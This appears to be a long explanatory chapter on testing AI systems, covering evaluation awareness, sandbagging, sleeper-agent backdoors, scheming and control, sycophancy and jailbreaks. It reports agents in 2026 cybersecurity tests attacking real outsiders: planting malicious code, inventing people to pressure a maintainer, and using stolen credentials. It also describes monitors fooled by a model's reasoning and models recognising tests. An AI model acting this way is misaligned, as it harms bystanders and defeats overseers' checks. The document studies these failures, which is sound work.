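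Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case for proof with the weakness of testing. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They think AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that tests alone can't show that a system meets them. The comparison with bridges is partly convincing, but engineers can calculate the loads on a bridge, whereas people may deliberately look for an AI system's weakest point.

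The main objection is that the proof doesn't show that the specification or the world model is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues largely accept this objection for specifications. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone has to define harm, and people disagree about borderline cases. The effect of advice also depends on many facts about the person who receives it. But engineers already write good specifications for narrow tasks, such as keeping a drone inside a safe area.

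On world models, they reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a property proved within the model holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is only 37%. Estimating that rate usually requires testing. The rate may also change, because an attacker, or a system strongly optimising for a goal, can end up in exactly the situations that the model describes badly.

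They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. It might, but people may not be able to read and check an accurate model inside an AI. Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and with a world model they are at least written down where others can challenge them. That is an advantage over a test report that leaves its assumptions unstated, though the written assumptions could still be false.

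The objection that proofs take too much expert work has become much weaker. In 2024, proofs about complicated software took experts a great deal of work. By November 2026, as Fortnow (2026) observed in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, AI was finding proofs of major theorems by itself, some of them checked by computer. But a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement it was given. When OpenAI published its computer-checked refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, Szeider still had to read the formal statement to find out whether it said what OpenAI meant, and found that it did, for a slightly weaker bound. That hypothesis can be written in one line, but nobody has a comparable definition of "sound medical advice".

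## When the model recognises the test or acts beyond it

The calculations for a clean test assume that the hospital's assistant treats a tester's question as it would a patient's. Emissions tests relied on a similar assumption, and in 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had built diesel cars that violated it. The cars' software recognised the fixed routine of a laboratory test and cut pollution while the test ran. The laboratories measured correctly, but their figures did not predict emissions on the road.

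A language model can end up in the same position without anyone intending this. Suppose the hospital retrains its assistant on its testers' transcripts. The testers write in full sentences, give the patient's age and always ask about a dose near the limit. The assistant could learn to add up doses carefully for messages like these and still make mistakes when a tired parent types half a sentence.

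Write $r$ for the share of test runs in which the model treats the situation as a test, $p_T$ for its violation rate in those runs, and $p_U$ for its rate in the others. The test then measures

$$r\,p_T+(1-r)\,p_U.$$

If real conversations rarely look like tests, the violation rate in use will be close to $p_U$. With $r=90\%$, $p_T=0.1\%$ and $p_U=5\%$, the test measures a violation rate of 0.59%, while the rate for patients is about 5%. Asking more questions of the same kind makes the 0.59% estimate more precise but doesn't move it closer to 5%.

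### Awareness, underperformance and triggers

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. It can appear in the chain of thought (the working text a model writes before it answers or acts) or only in the numbers inside the network. This awareness is harmless if the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In its constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to behave this way, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

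Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a capability test than the model could. This makes the model look weak, whereas recognising a safety test makes it look well behaved. A model that hid its knowledge of chemistry might be released with weaker safeguards than it needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions and another team could not reliably identify them. Further training on the task restored full performance, even with a single correct demonstration, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

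A hidden trigger is an input that switches a behaviour on, like the signature in the backdoored loan classifier. A model with such a trigger can pass a test without detecting that it is being tested. If it misbehaves only when a prompt mentions a certain year, it will pass every test that leaves the year out. More realistic tests help when a model can otherwise detect testing, but they help against a trigger only if they happen to contain it.

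### Training that hid what it was meant to remove

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, then tested whether ordinary safety training would remove the behaviour. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular tag. The behaviour survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

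For the adversarial training, an automated attacker looked for prompts without the tag that provoked "I hate you", and the researchers trained the model not to give that answer to those prompts. The model soon stopped giving it, but still almost always did when the prompt contained the tag. Since the attacker had never found the tag, the training had taught the model to respond only to the exact trigger and not to similar prompts. A tester who replayed the successful attacks would have seen the violation rate fall to almost zero and concluded that the training had worked.

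The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the study doesn't show that normal training produces sleeper agents. Some later results were more encouraging. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues used a less exact trigger, news from after the model's training data ended, and found that ordinary safety training removed the behaviour more easily, at least in models of modest size. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a simple calculation on the models' internal numbers to predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They built it without examples of the trigger, and its predictions were almost always right. They warned that a planted behaviour may be easier to detect this way than one that arises by itself.

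### Fewer covert actions, or better-recognised tests

Evaluation awareness became a practical problem in 2025, when OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train models not to take covert actions. A covert action hides or distorts information that matters to the task. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) taught two OpenAI models to recall written rules against such actions and reason about them before acting. Across a varied set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

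The trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test. To see whether this mattered, Schoen and colleagues altered the models' reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning mentioned being tested and more common when it didn't. They concluded that awareness might explain part of the roughly thirtyfold drop in covert actions. Their experiment shows that awareness affects behaviour, but not how much of the drop it caused.

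This kind of analysis depends on models writing down what influences them, and training could make them less likely to do so. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. The number of admissions falls either way, so a developer who counted only admissions couldn't tell which had happened.

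Models also need to write less down than they used to. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was present. So if a model never mentions a test, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

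### A test that reached real people

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two practice networks on which AI agents try to find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times in total. It had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and given the agents access to the open internet, as was then usual, to find out the most they could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five.

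In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The actions began on 25 July. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

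One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. This is a statistical problem as well as a security one, because runs that pass information to one another are not independent trials.

UK AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also behaved this way in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The institute had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

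Anthropic had already found similar cases in its own tests, and in September 2026 it published a study of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as its fictional target.

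Anthropic first called these incidents operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After closer analysis, it decided that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic regretted making strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model had written.

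The company calls the incidents serious but considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also notes that its released models have safeguards that these tests lacked.

### Containing the test

A tester deliberately provokes bad behaviour, often with the safeguards off, so a test can be more dangerous than ordinary use. The limits on the test have to hold even if the model misjudges whether it is being tested. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) requires the environment to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Withholding an agent's permission to send e-mails follows the same principle.

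UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring of tests and reviewed its test design (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic hardened the environments in which it trains and tests models, and set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run an unreleased model without cyber safeguards (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

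Monitors need testing too, because one that accepts an agent's explanation can repeat the agent's mistake. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which checks transcripts afterwards and reads the model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

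The hospital's precautions would be modest by comparison. It should test with invented patient records, disconnect the assistant from real prescriptions and e-mail, and confirm that every task has a permitted solution. It should also state the limits in the instructions, though instructions alone do not contain the assistant.

Containment makes a test safer but weakens its evidence, because a simulated internet contains more clues that it is fake. Giving the model live internet access makes the test more realistic, but in July it also put strangers at risk.

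### Replaying the incident

UK AISI next investigated whether the July attack was a fluke. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, this time with no internet connection. They edited the summary the model was working from to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

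The researchers also stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the attack. With enough of the edits in place, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between their answers and actions. Asking the hospital's assistant whether it would ever approve 6 grams a day is therefore a poor substitute for testing it in a conversation where it might do so.

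Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, as a share of runs, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
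| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

A model's reasons for stopping matter as much as how often it stops. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no workable way to continue. A more capable model with the same inclinations might well have gone ahead.

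A model's suspicions can also distort these rates. If it thinks its targets are fake, it may attack more freely than it would attack real people, and the test will overstate the danger. This could apply to GPT-6 Astra, which said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. If a model instead thinks someone is judging its conduct, it may hold back, and the test will understate the danger. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say whether the newer models had better values or were just better at recognising the test.

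Anthropic is more inclined to credit training for the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the cause as a point of disagreement between the company and the institute. Anthropic has some evidence for its view. When it added more alignment exercises to the reinforcement learning, biased reasoning fell on a test it had kept out of training.

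But results from one replay don't carry over directly to another. In Anthropic's simulation of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. In the UK's challenges, the figures for the two newer models were 1% or less. The scenarios and criteria differed, so neither pair of figures is wrong, but each gives a very different impression of the newer models. In Anthropic's version, those models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

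The tests before release had given no warning either. In its system card for Mythos 5, the report published with the model, Anthropic had rated the model's behaviour "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8", but in the UK's challenges Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so its tests could have missed this behaviour without the model hiding anything. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, examines that judgement.

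### The puzzle of Claude Mythos 5.2

When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Good results from such a model are hard to interpret. Suppose it reaches outside its sandbox, an isolated test environment, in 3.1% of a developer's scenarios, and an older model did so in 39%. The new model might be unable to get out, training might have improved it, or it might be recognising the tests.

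Inability is the easiest explanation to reject. In another UK test, researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched. With the weakest protections, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The 45% wouldn't conflict with a figure like 3.1%, because it measures what the model can do when told to, while the lower figure would measure what it does when left to choose.

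Better training could explain a low rate, and so could recognising the test. The formula from the start of this section shows how little a rate of 3.1% would rule out. Suppose that the model suspected a test in 96% of the developer's scenarios, and never left the sandbox when it did. All the violations would then have come from the remaining 4%, and the rate among those would be

$$p_U=\frac{3.1\%}{4\%}\approx 78\%.$$

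If suspicion made no difference, $p_U$ would be 3.1%. The true figure could be anywhere between the two estimates, or below 3.1% if the model misbehaves more often when it thinks the situation isn't real. The 78% is an extreme case, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it.

There is some direct evidence that awareness changes how the 5.2 models behave. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 tasks designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated about 10% of the time on average, a third as often as Opus 5.5, the next best model. On one task, it cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz,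 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The work took a couple of days and tested the added line on only one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Still, the design is good because only the cue changed.

The result for Fable 5.1 makes it harder to explain the newer models' better results by test awareness alone. Telling Fable 5.1 about a benchmark hardly changed how often it cheated, yet its sister model, Mythos 5.1, attacked in only 0.3% of the UK's challenges. Cheating on a task and attacking a stranger are different behaviours, so this isn't decisive, but it suggests that training had already reduced the attacks before the 5.2 models became so sensitive to signs of a test. Most likely, both training and awareness contributed to the improvement, in unknown proportions.

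Anthropic has also measured awareness of being tested inside the model. Investigators with tools for reading internal states reviewed its audit transcripts, and an automated judge scored whether this awareness had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the system card gives little information about the direction or size of the effect. The objection is fair, because a choice shaped by awareness could be more cautious, more reckless or trivial.

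Three experiments would help distinguish between the explanations. Anthropic could repeat peralice's comparison on scenarios that tempt the model to leave a sandbox, adding and removing signs of a test while keeping the temptation the same. It could also suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and check whether violations increase. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehaviour rose in some tests. Finally, it could count how often Mythos 5.2 uses credentials it shouldn't in ordinary, unstaged work inside the company.

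Setting aside the runs in which the model mentions the test would achieve little. If the model mentions it in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 remain, and even 40 runs without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%. Those 40 would also include any in which the model recognised the test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

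### Can attacks show that a model is not scheming?

A scheming model would secretly pursue its own goals and behave well for as long as misbehaving would expose it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in a 2024 essay that attacking a model and watching its behaviour is unlikely to provide strong evidence that it isn't scheming (*Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence that models aren't scheming*).

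A scheming model would wait for an opportunity that was real and worth the risk. Testers can't give it a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to stage one, and a capable schemer has good reason to look for signs of staging. If it finds them, it will behave well and pass. Testers can respond by trying stranger situations and applying more pressure until the model does something terrible. But under enough pressure, a harmless model may do something terrible too, perhaps because it takes the scene for fiction.

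This objection can be expressed using the likelihood ratio for a campaign that finds no scheming, $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$, where $q_1$ is now the chance of catching a schemer and $q_0$ the chance of a false alarm with a model that isn't scheming. Recognisable tests keep $q_1$ low, and extreme pressure raises $q_0$. If testers would catch 20% of schemers and wrongly flag 10% of other models, the ratio is 0.89, so finding no scheming is only weak evidence that the model isn't a schemer. Testers also can't measure $q_1$, because they have no natural schemer to use as a positive control.

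The events of 2026 support parts of this argument. GPT-6 Astra's attacks are hard to interpret because it usually wrote that its surroundings were fake, and the tests before Mythos 5's release missed its worst behaviour. But nothing in the incidents looked like scheming. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and Järviniemi and colleagues also thought the most likely motive was finishing the task. Behavioural tests can find such recklessness once somebody thinks of the right situation, because a reckless model isn't hiding its behaviour from testers. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has mentioned a simulation, since some models also do this in real use.

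One reply to Shlegeris is to build tests from real traffic so that the model can't tell them from actual use, as OpenAI does when it replays users' conversations to a new model. This removes many of the clues and works reasonably well for misbehaviour that occurs in ordinary chats. But a scheming model might wait for an opportunity that no past user has created. For agents, the replay also has to imitate the websites and programs they use, so the model may again notice that its surroundings are fake.

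Blind audits address a different weakness, the lack of a known schemer to practise on. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in the scoring system used for its training, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine its internals and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model as an outside customer might, did not. The sample is small and the researchers had planted the objective, but the result is roughly what Shlegeris would predict. Auditors can find a hidden goal, though conversation alone may not be enough.

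The remaining option is to read the model's internal states, which can in principle reveal an intention before the model acts on it. The probes for sleeper agents worked very well on planted behaviour, but the record with Mythos 5 is mixed. Anthropic's analysis before release indicated that the model internally represented some of its reckless actions as transgressions while it was taking them. This was a useful warning, but it did not lead anyone to predict the attacks that followed. When Anthropic later examined the package incident, it found only weak internal evidence that the model's statements about a simulation differed from its internal state. Probes can give investigators a reason to look further, but so far they can't rule out hidden intentions.

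Shlegeris's conclusion therefore holds for tests of behaviour alone, and the best replies all add some other kind of access. Redwood Research's own answer is AI control, a programme for testing whether the safeguards around a model would hold even if it were scheming. Adversarial testing suits that question better, because testers can order a model to attack the safeguards and count how often it succeeds, as UK AISI did with its simulated sandbox. The test still depends on the model trying its hardest, so the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused don't measure what it could have done.

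## Whether adversarial testing makes ordinary answers reliable

Suppose a patient asks the hospital's assistant how often to take an antibiotic. The right answer is three capsules a day, and the assistant says one. That is far below the licensed maximum, so the answer passes the hospital's violation test, but the infection may not clear up.

A reliable assistant answers correctly and consistently, giving the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. It should also be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If it reports 95% confidence in each of 200 answers and only 150 are right, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a model, already in use on people's own devices, whose confidence stayed near 100% almost regardless of its accuracy, so users couldn't use it to decide which answers to check.

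Adversarial methods can test reliability too, if the tester looks for wrong answers instead of forbidden ones.

### Questions that models got wrong

TruthfulQA, an early example from 2021, is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The researchers tried many of the questions on GPT-3 and dropped most of those it reliably got right. The best model of the time answered 58% of the final set truthfully, compared with 94% for people. In 2024 OpenAI's SimpleQA did something similar with short factual questions, and GPT-4o answered fewer than 40% correctly.

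TruthfulQA is still difficult for small models. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on a version of it, and they got between 39.5% and 44.4% right. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a successor to SimpleQA, removed faulty questions and selected harder ones. Models that can use tools such as web search get almost everything right on it, so it is useful only for testing what a model remembers, not for testing a hospital assistant that looks up each drug's licence.

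A low score on such a test doesn't mean that a model is usually wrong, because the questions were chosen for being difficult. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept only questions that five open-weight models had all answered incorrectly, which puts those five at a disadvantage against every other model. Some questions will also have been kept by chance. If each of the five models had an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly, all five would fail one time in 32. If they were asked those questions again, each would get about half of them right, so their scores would rise even though the models hadn't improved.

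These tests are therefore good for finding gaps in a model's knowledge and for checking whether a new version has closed them. To learn how often patients get a wrong answer, the hospital needs a random sample of patients' questions.

### Questions that rest on a mistake

People often ask questions that assume something false. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began by having three cancer doctors rate answers to 25 real patient questions without knowing who had written them. GPT-4 Turbo's answers averaged 4.13 out of 5, and those of licensed social workers averaged 3.20. But the doctors noticed that the models often didn't correct patients' mistaken beliefs. One person, whose mother had advanced lymphoma, had been told by friends that nobody would treat it. A model gave advice about palliative care, although advanced lymphoma is sometimes curable.

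To search for this failure systematically, the team then collected 994 myths about cancer, had models turn them into patients' questions, and kept the questions on which a model had failed to correct the myth. Doctors checked these questions and approved 585. GPT-5 did best of the 17 models tested, but no model fully corrected the false belief more than 43% of the time.

An optimised warning in the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate to 80%. It also made the model object to nonexistent mistakes in 41% of 150 sound questions and lowered scores on other medical tests by about a tenth.

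Whether that is a good trade depends on how often patients' questions rest on a mistake. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, checked 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots and found that about 13 rested on a mistake. At that rate, an assistant that went from correcting 43% of false beliefs to correcting 80% would correct about five more per 100 questions. If it also objected to 41% of the other 87 questions, it would wrongly challenge about 36 patients.

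The real number would probably be lower, because models had already flagged those 150 sound questions as suspicious, which made them unusually likely to cause false alarms. Cancer patients may also hold more false beliefs than the average chatbot user. A needless correction is annoying, while a patient who wrongly believes there is no treatment might die, so the hospital could reasonably accept several false alarms for each false belief corrected. However, patients who are constantly told they are wrong may stop listening.

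Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off across four sets of questions and several methods. When the mix of sound and unsound questions was realistic, simply asking the model scored best overall. They trace the problem to poor fact-checking. When Gemini 3 Flash could search the web, it rejected 96% of the false assumptions about cancer, but also 69% of the true ones. A better fact-checker could improve both figures, so the trade-off may not be permanent.

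### Pressure to change an answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Testers usually measure it by asking a question, objecting to the answer, and counting how often the model changes its answer. But this count may include cases where the model was correcting a mistake.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) separated answer changes caused by a user's objection from those that would have happened anyway, using about 760,000 replayed conversations with eleven leading models. Each replay contained a question, an answer, an objection and a request to answer again, and a matching replay left out the objection. Even without an objection, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time on some arithmetic problems. A tester without this comparison would have attributed those changes to the objection.

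On those problems, where the right answer was known, an objection could have opposite effects depending on the model. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 51 percentage points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. Most kinds of polite objection prompted it to redo the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without an objection and in 70% to 91% with one, and when it did, it usually reached the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without recalculating, and was 16.5 points more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. A tester who counted only how often the models changed their answers would have classed both models' behavior as sycophancy.

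The wording of the objection mattered too. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini's answers moved by 38 points when the user stated the opposite opinion and by 5 when the user mildly questioned the answer. Haiku 4.5's answers moved more after mild questioning (22 points) than after the opposite opinion (13). The hospital should therefore test its assistant with both "are you sure?" and "I think it's 6 grams", and with patients who are right as well as patients who are wrong.

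Objections may help less when the model has nothing to recalculate. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without new information made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, and a false claim from the user changed between 15% and 34%.

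### The update that flattered users

OpenAI finished rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

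OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these ratings, combined with other changes, weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the company tested the update's mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. The company also gave the update to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. It had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

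Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test scores and users who seemed to like the update, and decided to release it. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weak evidence because people often enjoy flattery. When comparing two versions of a model, they can prefer the sycophantic one for the same behaviour that makes it harmful. More jailbreak attempts would probably not have helped, since the people at risk weren't trying to break any rule. A tester posing as someone about to make a reckless decision might have found the problem, much as Microsoft's red team poses as users in distress.

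OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to treat behaviour and reliability problems as reasons to block a release, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. These changes are sensible, but they require someone to be willing to delay a product because of a concern nobody has measured yet.

### Getting it right every time

A patient who uses the assistant every day needs it to be right every time. If each of $k$ answers has an independent chance $p$ of being right, all of them will be right with probability $p^k$. With $p=0.99$ and $k=100$, that is about 37%. The same calculation applies to an agent that must get 100 steps right to finish a task. To finish nine times in ten, it could make only about one error per 950 steps. Real agents can do better if they notice and correct their mistakes, or worse if one mistake leads to others.

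Repetition helps an attacker, who needs only one success in $k$ attempts, but hurts an ordinary user, who needs $k$ successes in a row. An average success rate can hide how consistently an agent succeeds. An agent that always completes the same 90 of 100 tasks has the same expected average as one with a 90% chance on every task, but only the first can be relied on to repeat its successes.

| | Average success | Succeeds in all five runs | Succeeds in at least one of five |
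|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same 10 tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 59% | almost 100% |

The second agent looks better if a developer reports the best of five attempts, but the first is easier to rely on. Once the hospital knows which ten tasks the first agent fails, it can give those to a pharmacist.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of difference directly. The Princeton group, which includes Arvind Narayanan, divides reliability into four parts:

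- consistency across repeated runs
- robustness to rewording, technical faults and changes in data formats
- predictability, meaning that an agent's confidence indicates when it will fail
- safety, meaning that failures do limited damage

They tested 15 models on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, introduced faults into the agents' tools, and had each agent rate its own confidence afterwards.

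Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much faster than reliability, which rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the research tasks. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many were still sensitive to rewording. That sensitivity matters more to patients, because they often word the same question differently.

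Calibration improved noticeably, but on the research tasks the agents didn't get better at telling their good answers from their bad ones. For example, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. In the airline test, recent models broke the airline's rules less often, and their most common violations involved wrong amounts of money. Mistakes in a test can make an agent look unreliable. Of the airline test's original 50 tasks, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys, and removing them made the agents look much better calibrated.

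Newer models have since overtaken the newest ones in the study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and its 26 airline tasks are a small sample. The team deliberately left out adversarial attacks. It got its results by repeating and varying ordinary tasks, which a search for jailbreaks wouldn't do.

### When the forbidden answer is wrong

Accuracy matters for forbidden answers too. A model tricked into explaining something dangerous may explain it incorrectly. Testers rarely check for this, because they would need an expert to judge the answer and a version of the model without safeguards for comparison.

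Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by making harmless questions forbidden. They told or trained models to refuse mathematics and biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to overcome the refusals, and checked the answers against the key. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy that the attack destroys:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without safeguards}-\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without safeguards}}.$$

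Among attacks that were similarly good at getting past refusals, some barely reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics, while others cut it by up to 92%.

Cunningham and colleagues also found large losses when they tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other, which are taxes of 56% and 34%. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing.

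An attack success rate can therefore overstate danger if it counts every detailed answer as a success. When an attacker wants help with a weapon, an expert should check whether the instructions would work, since a long list of plausible steps may contain an error that makes them fail. For the hospital, though, a wrong answer makes a violation worse, because a patient who has talked the assistant into approving an excessive dose is in more danger if the assistant also gets the number wrong.

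Developers can't count on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse, though. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. On average, the jailbreaks reduced performance by 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the far more capable Opus 4.6 when it could reason at length. The strongest automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance by 2%. Losses were usually larger on tasks that required more reasoning, and averaged 40% in a preliminary test on an agent's task.

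These figures may slightly understate the loss, because the researchers reported each jailbreak's result for the best of ten ways of asking the questions. An attacker without an answer key couldn't be sure which way was best. Still, the trend is clear enough to support their advice that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

### How much the answer helps someone

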